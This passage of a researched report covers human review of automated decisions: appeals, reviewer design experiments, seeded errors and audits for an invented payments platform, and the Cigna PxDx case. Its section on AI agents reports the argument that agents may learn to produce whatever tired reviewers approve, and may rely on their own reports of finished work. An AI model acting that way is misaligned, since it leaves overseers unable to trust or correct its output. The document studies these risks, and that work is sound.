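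In Maynard's data, independent bodies outside the platform decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves, and notes that the data can't settle the question.

Missing evidence may be a better explanation. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, issued more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the body could examine the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 of them and found against the platform in 59% of those. Users won the rest by default. Counting these defaults would raise the share of decisions against platforms to roughly 87%, close to Maynard's figure. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) adds that in the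 vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, platforms could not or would not hand over the content.

The 59% figure is the better guide to how often a second judge disagrees with the platform, but it covers only cases that someone pursued and for which the platform produced the file.

### Who does not appeal

Every wrong call in baseball hurts one of two teams, and a player from that team is standing a few feet away. The player learns of the call at once and knows how to dispute it. Few people affected by automated decisions both learn of them immediately and know how to dispute them.

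Some people affected by a decision don't know that there is anything to challenge. A platform can hide a post from other users without removing it, a practice known as shadow banning, and the person who wrote it may think nobody responded because the post was dull. Others know about the decision but don't know that they can take it to an outside dispute body. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that most people in the EU had no idea these bodies existed when they began work in 2024. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe and has an interest in attracting cases, but the numbers are consistent with this claim. In the second half of 2025, users of the largest services took only 14,989 disputes to an outside body, about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected.

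The procedure itself can also be an obstacle. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not give users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

Even a free appeal takes time, and someone may need to write in a second language or find old documents. With K for the cost of that effort, a person gains by appealing only if:

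p × G > K + (1 − p) × V

Someone with little spare time has a higher K and won't contest some errors that a person with more time would. If poorer customers of the hypothetical platform appeal half as often as richer ones, its records will show half as many errors against them, even if its software makes errors equally often for both groups.

V is normally zero for an online complaint, but platforms may suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. The threat of suspension may discourage unfounded complaints, but it may also deter people who are right but unsure of themselves. The totals don't show how often it does either.

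Finally, some people benefit from the error. A seller whose counterfeit listing stays online has no reason to ask for a check, and buyers who might object don't know that the item is fake.

### Which errors challenges can find

A challenge can correct an error only if the error harms someone who notices in time, knows how to object and thinks objecting is worth the effort. The reviewer must then also recognise the error. These conditions are met much more often for some kinds of error than for others.

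| Error | Who is likely to notice | Can a challenge find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform blocks an honest payment | The customer, at once | Usually |
| It releases a payment that a thief made from someone's account | The account holder, perhaps days later | Often, but too late to prevent the loss |
| It lets a criminal move stolen money through a false account | Nobody outside the platform | Hardly ever |
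| It removes a harmless post | The author | Usually, if the platform sends a notice |
| It shows a harmless post to fewer people | Perhaps nobody | Seldom |
| It leaves a threatening post online | The target, if they see it | Only if someone reports it |

An organisation can move some errors up this table by sending a clear notice that gives a reason and a one-step way to reply. Notices won't expose errors that benefit the recipient, or harms spread so thinly that no one has reason to object. Finding those requires random audits, which don't depend on complaints.

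Until an organisation has audit results, it should be careful about using reversals to adjust its software. The hypothetical platform could reduce complaints about blocked payments by blocking fewer payments, which would make its reversal figures look better but let more fraud through.

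## Designing the review so that errors are caught

Fraudsters don't challenge wrongly approved payments that benefit them, so a platform has to rely on its reviewers to catch those errors. How many they catch depends on who the reviewers are, what the screen shows them, and how they work through a case.

### Choosing reviewers and making it easy to object

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had planted the errors. About half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

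Workers who had to type a correction objected less often, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Beck and colleagues put overall accuracy at 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for workers' characteristics and how long the workers took. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, whether or not the figure was wrong.

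Whether this matters depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Four of the seven figures that counted towards a worker's score were wrong, so if accuracy stayed the same, a rise of 3 percentage points in missed errors must have come with a fall of 4 points in false overturns. The invented payments platform's ranked queue contains 150 wrong payments and 450 correct ones. With the same changes, the platform would lose $900 an hour from 4.5 more escaped errors at $200 each, and save $900 from 18 fewer false overturns at $50 each. If each escaped error cost $3,000, the loss would be $13,500 an hour, and making objections easy would clearly be worthwhile.

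An organisation that wants reviewers to object more often can have one group flag errors and another correct them, as Beck and colleagues suggest. On the invented platform, a reviewer could stop a payment with one click and leave the phone call to a colleague.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But the task favoured sceptics because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. Among randomly selected payments, which are nearly all correct, the same habit would mainly lead reviewers to reject correct ones. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers rather than a team of sceptics.

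Knowledge of the rules may matter more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure that depended on a technical distinction.

Half of the workers could also win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this had no meaningful effect on their work. The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per worker, on top of a £1.95 fee, so a larger or more certain reward might have done more, though not for anyone who didn't understand the rule they were applying.

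### Telling reviewers that a machine made the proposal

Reviewers may treat the same proposal differently if they think a machine made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. A randomly chosen label credited the score to a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could easily see that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The teachers then gave their own mark.

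| Score shown | Average gap from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average gap from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the score was too harsh. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by about 14%. When the score was too lenient, chance could easily explain the difference. That last estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis also indicated that the label's effect depended on whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

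The score influenced teachers more than its label did. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark. On average, teachers removed only about 36% to 54% of that error, even with the checklist in front of them.

Wrongly blocking an honest payment is loosely comparable to giving a harsh mark. If reviewers respond to both in the same way, they may let too many automated blocks stand, so the platform should measure separately how often they catch wrong blocks and wrong releases. The platform could also leave the machine's name off the screen, though this would have little effect on reviewers who know that all their cases come from software.

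In a study by Goulas and colleagues, younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer most to harsh AI scores. Monash Business School's news article about the study, *AI blind spot*, presents this as a firm finding, but the researchers are more cautious because the margins of error for some of these groups overlap. An employer shouldn't use any of these traits to choose reviewers.

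### Warning reviewers about errors

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether tissue images showed a fictitious disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 images, including 10 of one type that it always got wrong. The table shows how often participants misclassified those 10 images.

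| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with the message | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | The same statement, but with "80%" and "correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% | About 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | The same general warning | 32% | 35% |

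The warnings helped in the first two experiments, but the small difference in the third could be due to chance. In Experiment 1, stating the error rate seemed to work better than stating the equivalent success rate, although that difference was not statistically significant either. An organisation loses nothing by stating the error rate.

The task was easy. In Experiment 3, people without AI advice misclassified only 4% of the same images, so even those who had received a warning made eight times as many errors. Some of the harm continued after the advice stopped. When participants then classified images alone, they misclassified 15% of this type if they had seen the warning and 24% if they had not, compared with 6% for people who had never had AI advice.

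Vicente and Matute cite earlier studies in which telling people about AI errors did not stop them from following wrong advice. Short training courses have a mixed record. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons on AI helped students regulate their use of a language model in a science task, but it cites a preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the grading experiment, told Monash Business School that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. She and her colleagues are developing a course for teachers based on this principle.

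A warning takes almost no effort to add and sometimes helps, so it is worth including. But the evidence is too inconsistent for an organisation to rely on warnings as the main safeguard.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

A reviewer who already knows the machine's answer tends to look for evidence that supports it. To avoid this, the system can show the case first and reveal the machine's answer only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The reviewer then makes a final decision. The organisation can also use the first verdicts to measure how accurate its reviewers are on their own, and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the machine's.

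Researchers call an interruption of this kind a *cognitive forcing function*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Another version has people consider why the machine's suggestion might be wrong. In one experiment the paper describes, this reduced over-reliance significantly more than ordinary explanations did.

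*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises experiments in which forced pauses reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations, at least for one-off decisions. But it cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of pause did not reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The pauses were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Recording a judgement first doesn't guarantee that reviewers will stick to it. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, participants did this but still deferred to the system in about half of the cases where they disagreed with it. A payments platform can prompt reviewers to reopen the record and choose the evidence that settles the disagreement. This can't prevent false confirmation, because the reviewer and the system already agree.

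People often find the most effective forcing functions frustrating, and too much interruption can harm their performance. The pauses also take time. Suppose recording a first verdict adds 30 seconds to each two-minute review on the invented platform. Staff would then complete 480 reviews an hour instead of 600. If the payments were chosen at random, the catch rate would have to rise from 60% to 75% to catch as many errors as before.

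The ranked queue makes the change easier to justify, because the platform would drop the 120 least risky cases. If 10% of those were wrong, the remaining 480 would contain 138 errors. Reviewers would then need to catch about 65% of them to match their previous 90 catches an hour. The platform could also limit first verdicts to large transfers, where a missed error costs the most.

### Choosing what evidence to display

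Research reviewed in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a machine's reasons does not alone reduce over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike. Showing the sources behind a suggestion worked better, because it encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

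The effort of checking may explain the difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A message such as "this payment fits the customer's usual pattern" does not meet that condition, because the reviewer would have to go through the customer's history to confirm it. If the software instead shows the payment's account number beside the invoice's, the reviewer can compare them in seconds.

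To avoid omission errors, the first screen should show the same full set of facts for every payment, without highlights. The machine's reasons can appear after the reviewer's first verdict.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer if the system says it isn't sure, although the effect depends on the wording. A payments platform should use such messages only if the software is less accurate when it says it is unsure. The evidence is thin for repetitive work, where a message that makes someone stop and think once may have little effect the two-hundredth time.

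### Shift length, rotation and practice

Well-designed screens are of limited use to a tired reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shared shifts for long or high-stakes work. They also recommend regular practice without AI help. Their position paper draws on other research to argue for these measures but doesn't test them.

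Mackworth's evidence for breaks comes from passive watching, so it doesn't establish how often payments reviewers should rest. A platform could start with a short break every hour, then compare the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in each session and adjust the schedule.

Rotation takes little extra staff time if the other work needs doing anyway. A payments reviewer might spend two hours on the queue and the next hour phoning customers or handling complaints. But staff who move between queues need to know the rules for each one, and the greenhouse gas experiment shows how badly people do without that knowledge.

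Practice without the automated system is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. The sessions need to include the correct answers, because participants in Vicente and Matute's study kept repeating an AI system's mistake after the system was switched off. Closed cases with known outcomes are suitable if the screen hides the automated system's original proposal.

### How AI agents may weaken the people who oversee them

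Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them, and the user also has their own work to finish. Users therefore rely on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests. They also get less practice at the task itself, which makes later mistakes harder to spot.

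The same process could affect future agents. If developers count every approval as a success and train on it, their systems may learn to produce whatever tired people approve. Confident summaries that are easy to skim would become more common, and users would check them even less carefully.

Research on automation bias and approval fatigue supports the claim that people overlook errors in what they approve. The evidence for the loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early findings, including reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show that the same people would be worse at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible effect on training but have not measured it. That possibility is still a good reason for developers to check approvals before training on them.

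They group their proposed remedies into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask for a judgement first, or ask "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Decision design | Limit what an agent can do without approval, group related actions into one review, and automate checks that need no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same |
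| Training and exercises | Practise without AI, study typical errors, and learn to notice one's own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Schedule breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approval, and remove targets that reward speed |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know that managers are timing them might also leave easy cases open for longer, which would make the figures useless.

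### Whether better reviews justify lower coverage

Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections, including that people will adapt to AI agents and that better tools will solve the problem. They don't address the objection that slower reviews leave more decisions unchecked. For cases chosen at random, a slower review catches more errors only if:

new catch rate > old catch rate × (new review time / old review time)

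Extra review time can only help up to a point, because a catch rate can't exceed 100%. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in two-minute reviews, no review longer than 3 minutes 20 seconds could increase the number of errors caught. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, a review twice as long would catch more errors overall if its catch rate were above about 27%. The objection is therefore much stronger where reviewers already do well than where they approve almost everything by reflex.

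The invented platform might adopt several remedies at once. A five-minute break each hour and 40 minutes of practice in a 40-hour week would take up 10% of staff time, leaving 1,080 staff-minutes an hour for reviews. At two and a half minutes per review, staff would complete 432 reviews an hour, and coverage would fall from 1% to 0.72%. If 10% of the 168 cases dropped from the ranked queue were wrong, reviewers would need a catch rate of about 68% to catch as many errors as before.

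An increase from 60% to 68% is plausible, but none of the experiments shows that payments reviewers would achieve it, so the platform would need to run a trial. It could also reduce the number of cases that need a person, as the proposals under "decision design" suggest. If automatic checks could reliably settle 168 of the 600 cases, for example by asking customers to confirm a changed account number, reviewers could do the slower reviews without leaving additional risky payments unchecked.

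### A specification for the payments reviewers

This specification is for the invented platform's ranked queue, where about a quarter of the software's proposals are wrong. The times are starting values for a trial.

| Part of the review | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Staff pass a test on the payment rules, including difficult cases. Their pay doesn't depend on how many payments they release or how fast they work. |
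| Workload | The team receives no more than 432 cases an hour. Each review takes two and a half minutes on average, and reviewers can spend longer on a hard case. |
| Notice at the start of a shift | "About one in four of the proposals in this queue is wrong." |
| First screen | The reviewer sees the payment, the invoice and the account history in the same layout every time. The screen doesn't show the software's proposal, risk score or highlights. |
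| First verdict | The reviewer chooses "release", "block" or "can't tell" with one click. |
| Second screen | The software's proposal appears with links to the records that support it. |
| Disagreements | The reviewer reopens the record and selects the evidence that settles the matter, whichever verdict they choose. |
| Final decision | Releasing and blocking take the same number of clicks, and neither requires a typed explanation. |
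| Unresolved cases | A senior reviewer takes any case that the first reviewer still can't decide. The platform holds the payment if the default rule for its risk and amount requires it. |
| Follow-up | Another team phones customers and corrects payment details. |
| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers take five minutes off each hour and move to other work after two hours. |
| Practice | Each reviewer spends 40 minutes a week on closed cases without the software's proposals, then sees the correct answers. |
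| Test of the design | After a month, the platform compares this design with the old two-minute review. It keeps the new design if the catch rate is above 68% and false overturns haven't risen. Otherwise, it limits the first verdict to transfers above $1,000 and runs the trial again. |

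## Showing that the checking works

The invented platform needs its catch rate to run the trial in that specification. Its ordinary records don't contain this rate because they list only the errors that reviewers found.

*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the gap in symbols. If a share p of V decisions are wrong and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, an organisation sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Reviewers on the platform's ranked queue catch 90 errors an hour, which could be 60% of 150 errors or 30% of 300. A rise to 100 could mean that the reviewers have improved or that the software has got worse.

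### Seeded errors

A platform that plants known errors in the queue can count how many its reviewers miss. If they catch 60 of 100, the estimated catch rate is 60%. With r for the catch rate and n for the number of seeded errors, the 95% interval is roughly

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.10

or 50% to 70%. That is too wide for the trial, which has to show a catch rate above 68%. Even if reviewers caught 70 of 100, the interval would run from 61% to 79%. Narrowing it to about 5 points either way takes some 370 seeded errors, or 12 hours of staff time at two minutes each. If 25 reviewers share 100 seeded errors, each sees four, far too few to judge an individual.

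Planting errors makes it possible to measure what share of them a checker finds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a software security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, or 86%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, but no one can calculate a detection rate for real flaws because no one knows how many the systems missed.

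Reviewers may not catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. The platform can test this with the same paper's coincident-failure ratio, dividing the miss rate on the software's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones. If reviewers missed 60% of the software's own errors and 40% of planted ones, the ratio would be 1.5, and the true catch rate would be 40% instead of the 60% measured on planted errors.

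The platform can recheck a sample of reviewers' work to find out how many real errors they miss. Reviewers confirm 501 of the software's decisions each hour, and 60 of those (12%) are wrong, so a careful check of 200 confirmed decisions would find about 24 errors. The platform should also recheck some of the 99 decisions that reviewers overturn each hour, since about 9 of those were correct.

Real past errors make better seeds than invented ones. But if the platform reuses only errors that its reviewers caught, the test will be too easy, so it should also include some that complaints or audits revealed later. It also needs to remove duplicate and mislabelled examples from the collection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an AI model for detecting vulnerable code whose score on a widely used test fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers cleaned up the test data in the same way.

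Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors, either because the account has no history or because they remember the payment from last month. They could then catch every seeded error while missing as many real ones as before. To prevent this, the platform can copy complete account records, vary the timing and retire each seeded error after a few uses. If reviewers catch 90% of the old seeded errors and 60% of the new ones, 60% is the better estimate of the share of real errors they catch. The experiment with added mammograms showed that seeded cases can be concealed.

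Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more alert. Six seeded errors an hour would barely change the error rate in the ranked queue, where a quarter of the decisions are already wrong. In a queue of randomly selected payments, they would raise the number of errors from 3 to 9, and the measured catch rate would probably be too high. In either queue, the platform has to intercept the seeded payments after review so that it doesn't pay out any that reviewers miss.

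### Random audits

Seeded errors can't reveal anything about payments that no reviewer sees. On the invented platform, the 59,400 unreviewed decisions an hour contain 150 errors (0.25%), half the total. Someone has to check a random sample of unreviewed payments to measure those errors.

Suppose one extra reviewer audits 30 an hour and has checked 1,200 after 40 hours. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − e)^1,200. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

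(1 − e)^1,200 = 0.05, so e ≈ 3 / 1,200 = 0.25%

Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. An auditor could therefore find no errors in a week of work while the software was still making almost 150 an hour among the unreviewed payments.

On average, the auditor would find three errors in 1,200 payments, an estimated rate of 0.25%. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.73%, or from 30 to 430 errors an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 38,000 audits, more than seven months of full-time work for one person. The platform can combine results from several months if neither the software nor the fraudsters have changed much over that period.

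At 30 an hour, each audit takes two minutes, no longer than an ordinary review. If the auditor also catches only 60% of errors, a week without finding any would rule out only error rates above 0.42%. An auditor who wrongly flagged 0.3% of correct payments would report 3.6 false errors alongside the three real ones. The platform should therefore have a second person confirm each reported error. It may also need to allow ten minutes per audit, in which case 1,200 audits would take 200 hours.

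### Estimating how many errors escape

The platform can combine the two measurements to estimate all its escaped errors:

escaped errors = errors caught × (1 − r) / r + unreviewed decisions × their error rate

= 90 × 0.4 / 0.6 + 59,400 × 0.25% = 60 + 150 = 210 an hour

Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in their queue, but the platform as a whole stops only 90 of 300 errors, or 30%. A manager who reported 60% as the success rate of human checking would make the platform look twice as well protected as it is.

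With 100 seeded errors and 1,200 audits, the plausible range is 39 to 90 for the estimate of 60 missed errors and 30 to 430 for the estimate of 150. Because the second range is much wider, extra measurement time is better spent on audits than on more seeded errors.

### Reading override rates, review times and escalation rates

Managers often rely on figures that the review software collects automatically. These are cheap and quick, but each has several possible explanations.

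| What the manager sees | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override fewer decisions | The software has improved | Reviewers approve without looking | Seeded errors |
| The average review time is steady | Reviewers work at a careful pace | A few long cases offset many hasty approvals | The spread of times, and whether reviewers open the records |
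| The software sends fewer cases to people | It makes fewer doubtful decisions | It is confident and wrong | Random audits |

An unchanged override rate can be just as misleading. The ranked queue's 99 overrides an hour consist of 90 catches and 9 false overturns. If the catch rate fell to 50% and the false overturn rate rose from 2% to 5.3%, the queue would produce 75 catches and 24 false overturns, which is still 99 overrides an hour.

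Reviewers can also average two minutes per case while doing poor work. They would reach that average if they approved 80% of cases in 15 seconds and spent nine minutes on each of the others. A short review isn't necessarily careless, because some errors are obvious. Managers should therefore compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors in short reviews and in long ones.

The invented platform's escalation rate never changes, because the platform always sends the riskiest 600 payments to reviewers. The lowest risk score among those 600 would be a better warning sign. If it rose from 5% to 8%, the platform would be leaving riskier payments unreviewed than before.

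### Deciding when to slow or stop the system

An organisation should decide in advance how bad results must be before it slows or stops the automated system. A manager who sets this threshold after a bad week will be tempted to put it just beyond that week's figures. Each threshold should be far enough from normal results that chance variation seldom triggers it, but close enough to catch a serious decline.

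| Invented example | Normal | Slow the system | Stop it | How often chance alone would slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught out of the last 100 | 60 | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 40 | About one batch in 60 |
| Errors found in 1,200 audits | 3 | 8 or more | 12 or more | About one audit in 84 |
| Real errors caught in an hour | 90 | 120 or more | 150 or more | About once a month |

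The platform can slow or stop the system as it does when too many cases go unanswered, by first delaying large transfers and then suspending immediate first transfers. Holding more transfers for approval would help only if the reviewers have time for them and aren't the problem. The platform should also investigate an unusually low number of catches, such as 60 in an hour.

These levels won't catch every problem. If the catch rate fell to 45%, a batch of 100 seeded errors would reveal it about four times in five. If the error rate among unreviewed payments tripled, an audit of 1,200 of them would reach the "slow" level about two times in three, but by then 40 hours would have passed and about 12,000 more errors would have escaped. Audits can detect gradual decline, but sudden faults call for automatic halts like those in trading systems.

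### The bias from retraining on reviewed cases

Organisations often use reviewers' decisions to retrain their software. On the invented platform, the software would learn mainly from payments that it had already rated as risky. It would learn almost nothing from the 150 errors an hour that it had rated as safe.

Treating every unreviewed payment as correct would be worse, because the training data would then label 210 of the 300 hourly errors (the 150 that nobody reviewed and the 60 that reviewers missed) as correct. The software would learn to score the kinds of fraud that escape as more likely to be legitimate, so it would rank them lower and send fewer of them to reviewers. Its accuracy on reviewed cases could still appear to improve.

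Including the randomly audited payments can reduce this bias if the platform weights them correctly. An auditor who checks 30 of 59,400 payments an hour samples one in 1,980, so each audited payment should count as 1,980. When the sample contains only a few errors, such large weights make training erratic, and the platform may have to cap the weights or audit more payments. It should also keep some audited payments out of the training data and use them to test the new version.

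If a platform blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. To find out, it can contact a random sample of the affected customers, or release a few low-value blocked payments at random and accept the occasional loss.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Measurements like these also matter when an organisation has to justify its decisions to the people they affect. In 2023, the US investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. They used a process called PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours if each review had taken two minutes.

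Cigna's PxDx software compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which the insurer considers a treatment necessary. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told reporters that Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

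One patient, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would have left about 95% of denials untested.

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete". In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. In a fuller statement, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, so patients don't lose care. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna maintains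 that its medical directors do review claims when the codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

The 94% figure is for claims that the software paid, and the 1.2 seconds is for claims that doctors denied, so one doesn't rebut the other. Cigna's statement gives no review times. The internal records don't show how many denials were wrong. A doctor who read every file might have upheld most of the denials, but Cigna would have had to examine a random sample to know.

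Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), a federal judge let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. The ruling didn't decide whether Cigna had broken the law. The parties were still gathering evidence when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026. They proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to request class-action status.

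### The responsibility vacuum

A signature on a decision shows who approved it, but not whether that person understood it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, examine this problem in companies where AI agents write software, automated tests check each change and a person must approve it. They distinguish *authority*, the formal right to make a decision, from *capacity*, the ability to understand the decision well enough in the time available to answer for it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

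Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents generate decisions at a rate G, and a person can properly check them at a rate H.
2. A company can raise G by running more agents, whereas people's time and attention limit H.
3. While G is no higher than H, the reviewer can understand each decision and take responsibility for it.
4. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, the reviewer no longer has time to understand any of the decisions, and relies on quick signals such as a notice that all tests have passed.
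5. The company still requires an individual signature, so the person with the authority lacks the capacity.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests makes this worse. A reviewer can read a list of passed tests faster than the code itself, so under time pressure each new test draws attention away from the code. When something goes wrong, the reviewer can point to the tests, which may depend on the agent's own report that it finished the job.

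They see three options. A company can generate fewer decisions, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. They consider the legal arrangements for the last option largely undeveloped.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they hold that it needs no measurements because it follows from their assumptions. These include individual approval of every decision, pressure to favour speed over thoroughness, and costly or irreversible errors. A company that follows the capacity rule avoids the problem by limiting what it sends for approval.

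The sudden breakdown in step 4 is less convincing. A reviewer with too many cases can still read some of them properly, and the patent examiners' work declined but did not collapse when their time fell by half. The claim about automated tests also needs evidence. At the software company that doubled its output, written human comments became rarer as AI reviews spread. This fits the argument, but the pressure to meet the output target could also explain it. More automated checks may also reduce errors even if people read less.

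Not understanding a decision doesn't remove legal liability for it. Knight Capital had to pay a penalty even though nobody had approved its trades individually. The greater danger may be that an individual reviewer takes the blame. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a system they don't meaningfully control.

On the invented platform, it would be unfair to blame the reviewers for the 150 errors an hour they never see. A named manager should be accountable for the ranking, the limits and the estimate of 210 escaped errors, and should have the power to stop the system.

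### Green's critique of human-oversight rules

Governments often try to make automated decisions safer by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies for government algorithms and identified two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt, which lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

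Letting the overseer overrule the algorithm doesn't solve this, because people may do so at the wrong times. In the face-matching experiment, participants overturned far more correct answers than wrong ones.

Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved.

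Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that institutions should be designed to allow for unreliable overseers, but notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on overseers' biases. He separates people who can influence a decision as it is made from those who check and correct it afterwards, because each group needs different safeguards. His six principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, legal accountability and transparency. A payments platform might apply them by renewing the reviewers' mandate only after a satisfactory audit by a separate team.

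*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for human oversight to work. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. If ProPublica's sources are right, Cigna's doctors could refuse a batch but lacked the information to know when they should.

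Green's evidence is a good reason to reject rules that merely require a person's presence. But oversight can work, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial, and Green's proposal would allow a system with that kind of evidence. Approval before adoption can't detect a later decline, so an agency would also need continuing audits. A private company, which has no equivalent of a public vote, would need some other outside check. Crootof and colleagues suggest learning from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where the rules cover people and machines together.

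### What European Union law requires

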